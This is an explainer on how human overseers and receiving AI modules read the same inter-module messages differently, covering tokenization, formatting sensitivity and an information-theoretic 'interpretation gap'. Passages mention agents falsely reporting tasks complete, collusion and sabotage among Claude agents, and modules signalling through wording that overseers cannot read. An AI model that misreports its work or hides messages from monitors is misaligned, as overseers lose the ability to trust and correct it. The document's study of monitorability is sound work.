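# How Humans and AI Models Read the Same Message Between AI Modules Differently

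## Text messages between AI modules and why people read them

Many AI systems divide a task among several models that write to each other in ordinary language. For instance, one model may describe a photograph, and another may use the description to answer a question. A *module* is a model, or a separately prompted call to a model, that does one part of a larger system's work. A *message* is the text that one module passes to another. The *sender* writes the message and the *receiver* acts on it.

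Most of these modules are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues. Two modules can be the same model under different instructions. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of how such systems communicate, describes the usual design as a set of separate calls, each with its own role. A planner proposes a strategy, a critic replies, and a coder edits the plan, all in text. Often little else passes between them. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit for testing models, a developer can offer one agent (a model that works through a task in several steps) to another as a tool. The agent used as a tool receives a single string of text and returns only its last message, according to the documentation page *Multi Agent* (UK AISI).

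*Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects a small model that accepts images, the perceiver, to a larger text-only model, the reasoner. The perceiver describes the image, and the reasoner can request more detail within a limit of five turns. The reasoner has no other access to the image. On MMMU Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, the text-only model DeepSeek-R1 scored 36.8% from the questions alone and 57.2% with a perceiver. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that took in the images directly, scored 56.7%.

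In a second arrangement, used in robots, a planner instructs an executor. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes a pair of Google DeepMind models that can sort objects into compost, recycling and trash. The planner looks up the local recycling rules, works out the steps and gives the executor a natural-language instruction for each one, which the executor turns into motor commands. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that a later version of the planner can hand execution to any lower-level action model, so a developer can replace the executor and keep the planner.

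In other systems a task moves down a chain of agents. Microsoft's developer guide *Ensure handoff reliability and context preservation* gives the example of a credit analysis in which one agent finishes the debt side and passes its results to an equity specialist, with a list of the securities that still need a valuation and a note on how those valuations fit into the overall analysis. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a larger team, in which one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work through a common database.

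### The hope of a legible system

A person who reads the messages to understand or check such a system is its *overseer*. People struggle to interpret the long arrays of numbers that a large model computes with, but the messages between modules are in English, and people hope these will make the whole system understandable. Liu describes the exchange as a readable trace that also serves as an audit log and a debugging surface. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* that natural language suits machines badly, but they accept that it makes systems easier to read and debug and lets people supervise and intervene.

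Modules could instead exchange their internal numbers directly. Liu estimates that one unit of text carries at most 15 to 17 bits of information, while the internal state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The receiver might have no use for most of that capacity, but choosing a word does discard most of the information about the alternatives and the sender's uncertainty about them. The narrowness of text appeals to overseers because, if text is the only channel, everything the receiver learns from the sender has to be in words that a person can read.

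Huang and colleagues print an exchange that shows how well this can work. The task was to identify which of several plant families a botanical illustration showed. The perceiver described long, narrow, grasslike leaves and added that the plant was probably aquatic or semi-aquatic. The reasoner wrote that the description would fit either grasses or sedges, then correctly chose sedges because they often grow in wet places. An overseer who reads those two turns can point to the remark that apparently decided the answer, and would know what to check if the answer were wrong.

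Using the log this way assumes that the receiver and the overseer take the same thing from the text. This is a reasonable starting assumption, because receivers learned their language from human writing, and DeepSeek-R1 could hardly have gained twenty points on MMMU Pro without using the meaning of the descriptions it received. But a high score shows only that the receiver uses the meaning, and other features of the text may also affect its answer. The log of one exchange cannot show whether the reasoner would still have chosen sedges if the perceiver had put the remark about water first or laid out the same description as a bulleted list.

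### How a receiver takes in a message

An image-describer paired with an answerer is a convenient example because the answerer knows the picture only through the describer's messages. Suppose a photograph shows a dog eating apples. The describer sends the message "The dog eats the apples" to the answerer, which must answer the question "Is the animal eating fruit?" An overseer reads the same message in a log.

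The answerer receives the message as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model uses each number to look up a vector, a list of values it learned in training. The model then computes with these vectors.

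Willison (2023), in *Understanding GPT tokenizers*, gives the numbers for this very sentence in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. (Later models use other numbers.) In that vocabulary a word and the space before it usually form one token, and "The" at the start of a text is a different token from "the" after a space. If the describer begins its message with a stray space and a small letter, the sequence changes:

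| Message | Token numbers |
|---|---|
| "The dog eats the apples" | 464, 3290, 25365, 262, 22514 |
| " the dog eats the apples" | 262, 3290, 25365, 262, 22514 |

A person reading the log may notice the small "t" but will think nothing of it. The answerer gets a different first number and therefore a different first vector. Other pairs look identical to a person. In an example from OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, "Red" is token 7738 at the start of a text and 2297 after a space. Altıntaş and colleagues test models on text in which a Cyrillic letter replaces the identical-looking Latin "a", and on text with zero-width characters, which take up no room on the screen. These are all differences in *surface form*, which is everything about a text that can change without changing its meaning to a human reader, such as layout, punctuation, order and choice of synonyms.

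The token sequence also depends on which model receives the text. *Antidisestablishmentarianism* is nine tokens for Claude and five for Gemini or Grok, according to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), a comparison of tokenizers. If a developer replaces the receiving model, its input can therefore change even when the logged text is identical.

None of this proves that the answerer will behave differently. A model can learn that 464 and 262 stand for the same English word, and models largely do. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found them robust to unusual ways of splitting the same text. Changing the characters themselves seems to matter more. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) that differed only in their tokenizers, and gave them easy questions. The models lost on average 15% of their original accuracy when English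 text contained typing errors, odd spacing or look-alike letters, and 53% when it contained decorative characters, such as letters inside circles. These models are small, but the larger, commercial-scale models the team also tested were only modestly more robust.

The model combines each token's vector with information about the token's position, so it processes a description at the top of a long input differently from the same description at the bottom. The answerer also never receives the description alone. *Latent-Lens* (2026), a study of small language models that work with vision models, prints the template it uses for a text-only answerer. The template contains a line stating that a vision model looked at the image and responded, followed by the description in quotation marks, an instruction to answer in a single word or short phrase, the question, and the word "Answer:". The interface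 adds more tokens; OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* mentions formatting tokens that mark each message's role and boundaries. An overseer who reads only the description misses the rest of what the answerer took in, and the parts interact. In the *Latent-Lens* template, the description directly follows an opening quotation mark, so a stray space at its start is enough to change the first word's token.

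From the whole input the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score of token $k$, its probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The system then takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

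A message affects the answerer's whole probability distribution, but the log records only one outcome. In an invented example, the answerer gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80 after one version of the dog message and 0.55 after the other. If the system always takes the most probable token, the overseer sees "Yes" both times and can't tell that the versions had different effects. If the system samples from the distribution, the answer may change from one run to the next even when the message stays the same, so a single surprising "No" is weak evidence about the effect of the wording.

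### Errors, omissions and concealment

Messages between modules can also fail for the more familiar reason that the sender is wrong. If the describer mistakenly writes "The dog chews a tennis ball", the answerer will reply that the animal is not eating fruit, and the fault is entirely the describer's. Huang and colleagues found a sizeable group of MMMU Pro questions that GPT-4o answered correctly when it took in the image itself but that the two-module system got wrong, often because of errors in perception or communication. The quality of the describer matters a good deal. When Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025), in *Downscaling Intelligence*, shrank the language model inside a describing module from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters, average accuracy fell by 0.15 on the kinds of task it had trained on and by 0.07 on a benchmark it had not trained on. Agents that act can misreport too, and Zhou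 and colleagues cite experiments in which agents described a task as complete without having carried it out.

A message can also be accurate but leave out what the receiver needs. "The dog is eating" is true of the photograph but doesn't help answer a question about fruit. *Position* (2025), a paper on visual reasoning, argues that some spatial content is hard to put into words and is lost before any reasoning over text begins. Huang and colleagues met a similar problem when preparing training data. They discarded questions for which no simulated conversation reached the right answer, and they attributed most of these failures to images too complex or abstract to convey in text. In chains of agents, the losses add up. Microsoft uses the term "context collapse" for what happens when one agent summarizes its work, the next summarizes that summary, and so on.

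An overseer can look for both problems by comparing the message with the sender's input. *VRIQ* (2026), a benchmark of visual puzzles, automates this comparison. A judge model, GPT-5.2, checks each description against a verified reference and marks whether it reports the relevant objects, layout and answer options correctly. In *VRIQ* the same model writes the description and then the answer, so it may still use a detail from the image that it left out of the description, which a model that receives only the text cannot do.

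In concealment, by contrast, the sender uses its text to keep something from the overseer. The describer might mention apples as a signal that the answerer can interpret but the overseer can't. The worry has some basis, because Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. But a code between two modules can also arise without any intent to conceal, as a by-product of developers training the sender and receiver together.

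The *interpretation gap* is the part of a message's effect on the receiver that its meaning to a human reader does not explain. It can exist even when the message is true and complete, with nothing hidden in it. In the example, the dog is eating the apples, the message describes this accurately, and an overseer who compares the log with the photograph finds nothing to correct. If the answerer is still less likely to reply "Yes" because the message began with a space and a lowercase letter, the cause is how the answerer processes text, and a more honest or observant describer would not remove it. To detect the effect, someone has to change the message while keeping its meaning fixed and observe how the answerer responds.

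## What it means for a reader to miss part of a message

The exact text of a message, together with the receiver's prompt and weights (parameters), determines the probability of every output the receiver could give. A log can therefore contain everything an engineer needs to rerun the receiver. But an overseer may still be unable to explain what the receiver did, because they read for meaning, and many different texts can share the same meaning.

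Even rerunning a model on the same message can give slightly different probabilities. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and on a shared server the order depends on how many other requests the machine is handling. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model 1,000 times for a text about the physicist Richard Feynman. The model always took the most probable token, yet it produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 responses were identical. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models alongside varying numbers of other prompts and found that these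 errors noticeably shift probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but hardly affect those near 0 or 1. Engineers can remove these errors, which don't come from the message, if they accept some loss of speed, but the difference between a text and its meaning would remain.

### The gap in bits

Let $M$ be the message, $Y$ the receiver's output and $S$ what a human reader takes the message to mean. Each message has one reading, but several messages can share the same reading. The receiver's other inputs, such as its instructions and the question, stay the same.

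Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has none. $H(Y|M)$ is the average uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the message. The *mutual information* $I(Y;M) = H(Y) - H(Y|M)$ is therefore the amount by which the message reduces uncertainty about the output. A standard identity, the chain rule, splits the information in the message and its reading together:

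$$I(Y;M,S) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;M|S)$$

Since the message already determines the reading, adding $S$ to $M$ adds nothing, and the left side is simply $I(Y;M)$. This gives

$$I(Y;M) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;M|S)$$

Here $I(Y;S)$ is the part of the message's effect that its meaning accounts for. The interpretation gap is $I(Y;M|S)$, which equals $H(Y|S) - H(Y|M)$. It measures how much better someone who knows the meaning could predict the output if they also knew the exact text. The gap is zero when all the texts that share a meaning give the receiver the same output probabilities. The equation also holds if different people read the same text differently, as long as their readings don't influence the receiver.

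Take an invented system in which one module summarizes customers' requests and another approves or refuses refunds. The summarizer has four ways of reporting the same request and uses each equally often:

| | Wording | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | "The kettle arrived broken and the customer wants a refund." | 0.9 |
| B | "The customer wants a refund, as the kettle arrived broken." | 0.7 |
| C | "Kettle arrived broken; customer wants refund." | 0.4 |
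| D | "REFUND WANTED. Kettle arrived broken." | 0.2 |

The overall approval rate is 0.55, which has an entropy of 0.993 bits. The entropies for the four separate wordings are 0.469, 0.881, 0.971 and 0.722 bits, or 0.761 on average. The gap is the overall entropy minus this average, about 0.23 bits. Because all four wordings have the same meaning, the gap is also the message's entire effect.

Now suppose the reason given in half of all messages is instead that the customer has changed their mind, and the approver grants 5% of those requests however the summarizer words them. The whole message then carries 0.36 bits of information about the decision, with 0.24 from the meaning and 0.12 from the gap. An overseer would be right to think that the reason for the refund matters most, but would miss about a third of the message's effect.

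These figures depend on the summarizer as well as the approver. If the summarizer always used wording A, the gap would be zero, even though the approver would be just as sensitive to capitals. That sensitivity would show up only when someone replaced the summarizer or changed its style.

### Noise and channels

How much the gap should worry an overseer depends on why the summarizer chooses one wording over another. The choice may depend on something in the summarizer's input or internal state, such as whether the customer has claimed a refund before. Suppose half of the customers have, and the summary never mentions it. If the summarizer uses A or B for new claimants and C or D for repeat claimants, the approval rates are 0.8 and 0.3 respectively. The customer's history then provides about 0.19 bits of information about the decision (the decision's entropy, 0.993, minus the average entropy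 of the two rates, 0.802). The overseer sees the same request in every log entry and has no sign that history affects the decision.

If the summarizer picks its wording at random, the approval rate is 0.55 for both groups and the decision reveals nothing about the customer's history. The interpretation gap is 0.23 bits whether the wording is random or depends on that history. Random wording adds noise to the decision, while wording that depends on the history carries information about it that the overseer misses. This can happen without intent, since the summarizer could have learned a curter style for repeat claimants from old customer-service records.

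There is a general limit on what such a channel can carry, provided the receiver can learn about $X$ only from the message:

$$I(X;Y|S) \le \min\{\,I(X;M|S),\; I(M;Y|S)\,\}$$

The limit follows from the data processing inequality, by which computing on data cannot increase the data's mutual information with anything else (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020, *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*). $X$ affects the output only through the message, so the output cannot carry more information about $X$ than the message does, or more information about $X$ than it carries about the message. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, applies the same inequality to models that describe another model's internal state in English, and concludes that the description can carry no more information than the state does. In the refund example, the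 two quantities on the right are 1 bit and 0.23 bits, and the 0.19 bits are below both. The limit fails if the approver can also look up the customer's history in a shared database.

A channel therefore needs a sender whose form varies with $X$ and a receiver that reacts to form, but these two conditions are not enough. If the summarizer used wording A or D for new claimants and B or C for repeat claimants, its wording would fully reveal a customer's history. The approver would also react to the wording as strongly as ever. But each pair averages 0.55, so the decision would not depend on history.

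In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues draw a similar distinction for whole messages, between *positive signaling*, where messages depend on what the sender observes or does, and *positive listening*, where messages change the receiver's behaviour. In simple games between trained agents, they found messages that predicted the sender's next move but that the other agent ignored. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) notes more generally that a receiver may disregard a message no matter how informative it is. The same two conditions apply to the interpretation gap, but there they concern only differences in form between messages with the same meaning. For example, finding that a message's layout reflects the sender's confidence would not show that any receiver uses that information.

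Lowe and colleagues also warn that averaging can hide a message's effect. In one of their examples, an agent always announces its move truthfully, and its partner picks the best reply under payoffs that change every round. Over many rounds, each reply follows each announcement equally often, so a measure that pools the rounds comes out at zero even though the partner uses every announcement. An approver could likewise favour terse summaries for small refunds and full sentences for large ones. Pooling all refunds might then hide an effect that is large in every case, so the calculation has to hold the rest of the receiver's input fixed.

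### Information that depends on the reader

Mutual information assumes a reader who can carry out any calculation. By that standard an encrypted message tells an eavesdropper as much about an opponent's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computing power would break the code. Xu and colleagues proposed *usable information* to fix this. They describe a reader by the set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods the reader is able to use. If $f[M](Y)$ is the probability that method $f$ assigns to the actual output after seeing the message, the reader's remaining uncertainty is that of the best method available:

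$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|M) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[M](Y)\big]$$

Usable information is how much a message reduces a reader's uncertainty about $Y$, $I_{\mathcal{V}}(M \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|M)$. It equals mutual information for a reader without limits, but processing the message can increase it for a limited reader, so the data processing inequality no longer applies. For example, decrypting a message raises the usable information from almost nothing to whatever the plain text holds.

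In the refund example, an overseer with the approver's weights and enough computing power could use all 0.23 bits of the gap, while one who reads only for meaning can use none. An overseer who has looked through hundreds of decisions may have noticed that capitals go with refusals, and can then use some of the 0.23 bits. That experience increases the overseer's usable information but doesn't change the interpretation gap, because the capitals still don't change what the message says about the broken kettle. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of usable information, which is the information in one variable that a reader can use beyond what another variable supplies. Applied to a message and its meaning, it connects the two ideas by measuring how much a particular reader gets from the message's form after understanding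 its content.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, estimated usable information for models and for people, using product listings from the online marketplace Etsy. They had GPT-5-mini mark each listing "select" or "pass", then trained one model to predict the marks from the listings and another to predict them without seeing the listings. They measured usable information as the difference in how well the two models predicted. Listings from after ChatGPT's release carried 0.143 bits more usable information about GPT-5-mini's choices than earlier listings, out of a possible increase of 0.355 bits. For human readers, the change in usable information about human choices was −0.015 bits, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.044 to 0.014.

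So a body of text can become more informative to a model without a detectable change for people. The human figure is less reliable than the model's because it relies on respondents' own estimates of how well someone else could predict their choices. The increase for the model also probably did not come from how the listings were written. When GPT-5-mini reworded the older listings and kept their facts, usable information rose by only 0.019 bits. This suggests that the newer listings mostly said different things, whereas an interpretation gap requires texts that say the same thing.

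### Who decides that two texts mean the same

The size of the gap depends on how finely the reader distinguishes meanings. Suppose a second reader of the refund messages thinks the capitals in wording D make the customer sound unreasonable, so D has its own meaning for this reader. The difference in meaning then accounts for 0.12 bits of the approver's behaviour, and the gap falls from 0.23 bits to 0.11. A reader who gave every text a separate meaning would find no gap.

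Denamganaï uses a logical standard, on which two texts are paraphrases if each entails the other. That suits plain statements of fact, but people respond to more than what a sentence entails. Frey and Ethayarajh cite a classic finding that patients are far more likely to consent to a treatment described by its survival rate than by its mortality rate, though either number implies the other. By the logical standard, the two descriptions are the same message, so the patients' different responses count as an interpretation gap. A critic could reply that a survival rate also reassures people, and that this reassurance is part of what they take from the message.

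Tone and layout can also carry meaning. A numbered list can suggest a ranking, capitals can suggest urgency, and "I think" can indicate how far to trust what follows. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, note that even small changes of wording in a clinical description can shift the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable, and they accept that no rewording is guaranteed to preserve meaning. Anyone who treats everything that looks like formatting as meaningless may wrongly count a receiver's sensible response to it as a fault.

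Researchers can also misjudge whether rewording a prompt changes what it asks for. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts, four of which they classed as minor variations. One of the four, a "formatting tweak", told the models to use no titles or colons. That is an instruction, so a change in output was the correct response, and 99.99% of the models' ideas contained no colon. The models also gave fewer ideas and repeated themselves more, with the share of unique ideas falling by 5.9 percentage points.

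Meaning also depends on what the reader knows about the situation. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora* (Cheng and Cotterell, 2026) uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" The word conventionally names a slab, but the other builders understand that they should bring one. The paper divides a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning, given only the words, into a part that context would resolve and a part that would remain. A receiver with the full task instructions has such context, as the other builders do, but an overseer who opens the log at a single message may not. Without it, the overseer would mistake some of the receiver's reactions to meaning for reactions to form.

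A *meaning-preserving rewrite* is a changed version of a message that human readers judge to say the same thing. These readers should resemble the people who will oversee the system, and they should see the same prompt and earlier messages as the receiver. They should also make their judgement before anyone looks at the receiver's outputs, because a tester who already knows that the approver refuses requests in capitals can easily argue that capitals always meant something. The system's success can't settle whether a rewrite preserves meaning, since Denamganaï proves, for the models that describe internal states, that consistently swapping what words mean can leave a pair's joint score unchanged.

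### Why the unchanged message is the baseline

A receiver that draws its answers at random can give different answers to the same message. In the refund example, two runs on wording A give different decisions 18% of the time, and two runs on wording B do so 42% of the time, an average of 30%. One run on each wording gives different decisions 34% of the time. Someone who compared only runs on different wordings could attribute all 34 points to the change in wording, although 30 of them would appear without it.

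In the formula for the gap, $H(Y|S) - H(Y|M)$, this randomness is $H(Y|M)$. A tester who runs each message only once cannot estimate it and effectively treats it as zero, so every difference between outputs looks like an effect of the text. Running each unchanged message many times gives an estimate. A small number of runs still tends to exaggerate the gap, because approval rates differ a little by chance. Comparing two batches of runs on the same message shows how much.

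The baseline, which is how much answers vary when the same prompt is rerun, makes a large difference in practice. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared the answers of 42 models to 30 open-ended queries and to paraphrases of them. Answers to the original and to its paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.781, compared with 0.821 for repeated answers to one unchanged prompt, so rewording accounts for a drop of only 0.04. Haase and colleagues collected 100 answers from each model to each prompt. Reruns of the same prompt produced 10.56% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.70% of the variance in how many ideas there were. The second figure is about eight times the share due to differences between prompts, even though some of those prompts asked for quite different approaches. Minor rewordings scored about the same on originality as the standard prompt.

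Yang and colleagues show that the right baseline depends on the question. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. It changed 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead, so the first result is not evidence that the model is particularly sensitive to gender. In a separate test on medical advice, they made 24 comparisons across changes of gender and style, three kinds of decision and two models. The effect was larger than the variation between runs of the unchanged prompt in 14 comparisons, but in 12 of those it was indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

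A study of gender bias subtracts the effect of paraphrasing, whereas a study of the interpretation gap measures that effect and subtracts the changes that occur when the same message is rerun. The figure of 14.1% therefore can't serve as an estimate of the gap, because some of those answers might have changed on a rerun and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning. Any estimate also depends on which rewrites are used and how much they change. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of a small Llama model's decisions about whether patients could manage at home that changed rose from 6% to 14%. The most relevant set of rewrites is the range of wordings the sender actually uses.

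Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability that leave the most likely answer in place, and it can record a change where there was none if the scoring program fails to recognize an answer in a new format. Yang and colleagues prefer to compare the probabilities directly, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two equally likely wordings with the same meaning, the divergence equals the interpretation gap, which is about 0.05 bits for wordings A and B. Testers can calculate it when the answer is a single token and the developer makes the probabilities available. For a receiver that writes a long answer, or a commercial model that returns only text, they have to estimate the effect from repeated runs.

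## Formatting, punctuation and spelling

A describer might send "Description: The dog eats the apples" in one run and "DESCRIPTION - The dog eats the apples" in the next, and an overseer who reads for meaning would probably not notice the difference. Most of the evidence on how models react to such changes comes from researchers who altered test prompts, rather than messages between modules, and measured benchmark scores. A receiver takes in both prompts and messages as tokens, so there is no obvious reason for it to react differently to changes in messages. But a sending model would rarely make some of the changes tested, such as heavy misspelling.

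### Changing one character

To compare formats fairly, researchers need a rule for which ones count as equivalent. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines one with a grammar. The grammar treats a prompt as a series of fields, joined by spaces or punctuation. Each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and the text itself. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, even if they differ in separators, spacing, descriptor capitalization or list numbering. "Passage: … Answer: …" is therefore equivalent to "PASSAGE - … ANSWER - …", but it would not be if "Text" replaced "Passage". The grammar leaves little room for a change of meaning, although it produces some formats that few people would choose, such as one with double colons.

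The team applied the grammar to 53 classification tasks. Each prompt gave the model one or five solved examples and then a new case, all in the same format. For each task, the team drew ten formats at random and calculated the *spread*, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model Meta released in 2023, was 76 points.

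Some of the largest effects came from adding or removing a single character. In a task about types of stereotype, LLaMA-2-7B scored 4.3% when a colon followed the descriptors "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. In another task, adding a space after a double colon raised accuracy from 7.6% to 63.8%. Capital letters had no consistent effect. Writing the descriptors in lower case added 10 points in one task, while writing them in capitals added 7 points in another.

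These are extreme cases. The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it tends to grow as more formats are tested. With 320 formats, the largest spread was 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 56 for GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5's median spread was only 6.4. A sender that uses two or three layouts will seldom include both the best and the worst. The typical effect of one small change is more informative for an overseer. Sclar and colleagues found that 11% or 24% of single changes, depending on how they scored the answers, moved accuracy by at least five points.

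They also could not predict whether a change would raise or lower accuracy. They made two small changes in succession and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, which is what randomly shuffling the three scores would produce.

### Plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML

Messages between modules often differ in their overall layout. A sender may write ordinary paragraphs or use Markdown, which marks headings and lists with characters such as # and *. It may also use JSON, which puts named fields inside braces and quotation marks, or YAML, which shows the same structure with indentation. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same instructions, examples and questions in all four formats.

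On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GPT-3.5-turbo scored 59.7% with JSON, its best format, and 50.0% with Markdown, its worst. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored higher with Markdown (81.2%) than with JSON (73.9%). The best formats for two versions of GPT-3.5 were largely the same, but those for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often had little overlap. If a developer replaces the receiving model, a layout chosen for the old model may therefore work poorly for the new one.

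Prompt format made the biggest difference on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, where the older version of GPT-4 solved 76% with a plain-text prompt and 22% with JSON. The newer version solved between 83% and 87% in every format, and the difference between its best and worst formats was not statistically significant.

Converting text between formats can accidentally change its content. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, reports that descriptions of software tools were rewritten from JSON into more compact layouts, and that early versions of the converter left out or distorted some of the information. A model that then used a tool wrongly would have been reacting to a difference in meaning, not just in format.

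He and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to only 16% of MMLU questions when they switched the prompt between Markdown and JSON. Their comparison probably counted some responses as different even though they expressed the same choice in different words. An agreement of 16% is hard to explain if the model was choosing between four letters each time. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly in one format and 50% in the other, and the two sets of correct answers are unrelated, it will give the same correct answer in both formats on 30% of the questions.

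### When the scoring is at fault

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring errors account for much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature. Many evaluations search the model's reply for an exact string such as "B", so they mark "The answer is ice" wrong even when ice is option B. Others generate no reply and compare the probabilities of the option letters as the next token, even if the model would have begun a sentence instead. In both cases, a new prompt format can lower the score by changing how the model would express an answer that is still correct.

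The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the templates fell from 0.28 under the usual scoring to 0.005 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, where the usual scoring program could already recognize equivalent expressions, scores varied little under either method.

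However, average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of the questions, the replies to the 12 templates were all right or all wrong, which they treat as strong agreement. For the other 27%, and for 48% on a benchmark of graduate-level science, whether the model was right depended on the template. Formatting was not the only cause, because GPT-4o wrote the templates as paraphrases that also varied the instructions.

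The objection applies to the 76-point spread because Sclar and colleagues scored answers by ranking the probabilities of the options. The spread shows that formatting can greatly change those probabilities, not that the model lost the ability to do the task. The programming scores that He and colleagues report may have a similar weakness if the JSON prompt led GPT-4 to wrap correct code in something that the tests could not run.

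The objection is weaker for a system of modules. A shift in the receiver's output probabilities is part of the interpretation gap even if the receiver reaches the same conclusion. If the next component is a program that accepts only a single letter, a correct answer in a full sentence will still make the system fail. But an overseer who wants to know whether a message changed the receiver's judgement needs to separate such cases from real changes of answer.

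### Newer and larger models

Larger models were not always less sensitive to formatting. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 different characters between the solved examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. On MMLU, the spread in scores was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16 for Llama 3.1 70B. On ARC-Challenge it was 6 points for the smaller model and 3 for the larger, but on a test of common sense it was 29 for the smaller and 40 for the larger. GPT-4o scored 79% on MMLU with "@" between the examples and 33% with a question mark, though its mean over all the characters was 69%, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance in its scores.

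The broadest recent test is a benchmark from researchers at Meta and their collaborators. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways and gave them to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and several open models. These are some of the changes in average accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt contained no solved examples:

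| Model | Typos | Runs of spaces | Spaces around punctuation | Quotation marks at both ends | Blank lines at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −4.3 | −6.5 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5 | −9.3 | −4.5 | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −7.5 | −1.5 | −0.1 | −4.6 | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −7.5 | −5.5 | +0.1 | −6.7 | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.3 | −9.4 | −1.1 | −21.6 | −3.3 |

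Any overseer would notice the damage described in the two left columns. By default, each word had a 50% chance of typos, and each character in an affected word had a 50% chance of changing. The runs of spaces could appear after any character, even within a word. Human annotators and a judge model found that nearly all the altered questions still had the same answer, but a person would need effort to read them.

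The other three columns show changes that an overseer is more likely to overlook, and these mostly had little effect on the commercial models' scores. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 21 points and Claude's by less than two. Blank lines slightly improved Claude's score. GPT-5 was the exception, losing 3.7 points when spaces surrounded the punctuation.

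Sensitivity to inconspicuous formatting seems to fall as models become more capable, but sensitivity to damaged text does not clearly fall. GPT-5 lost as much accuracy to typos as the smallest model in the table. The comparison between open and commercial models needs some caution because Romanou and colleagues scored the open models by the probabilities of the answer options, a method Hua and colleagues criticize, but had the commercial models write out the answer's letter. The open models' baselines also differ between tables, with Qwen3 32B at 55% in one and 82% in another. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and both companies have since released stronger models.

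Reasoning in writing made more of Claude's answers correct overall, but it reduced the average loss from the harsher changes (typos, missing small words and extra spaces) only from 2.8 points to 2.4. In programming tasks, models copied the damage into their own output. After reading prompts with split words, they wrote lines such as `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which cannot run. Hua and colleagues' objection does not apply here, because a more lenient judge would not make the program work.

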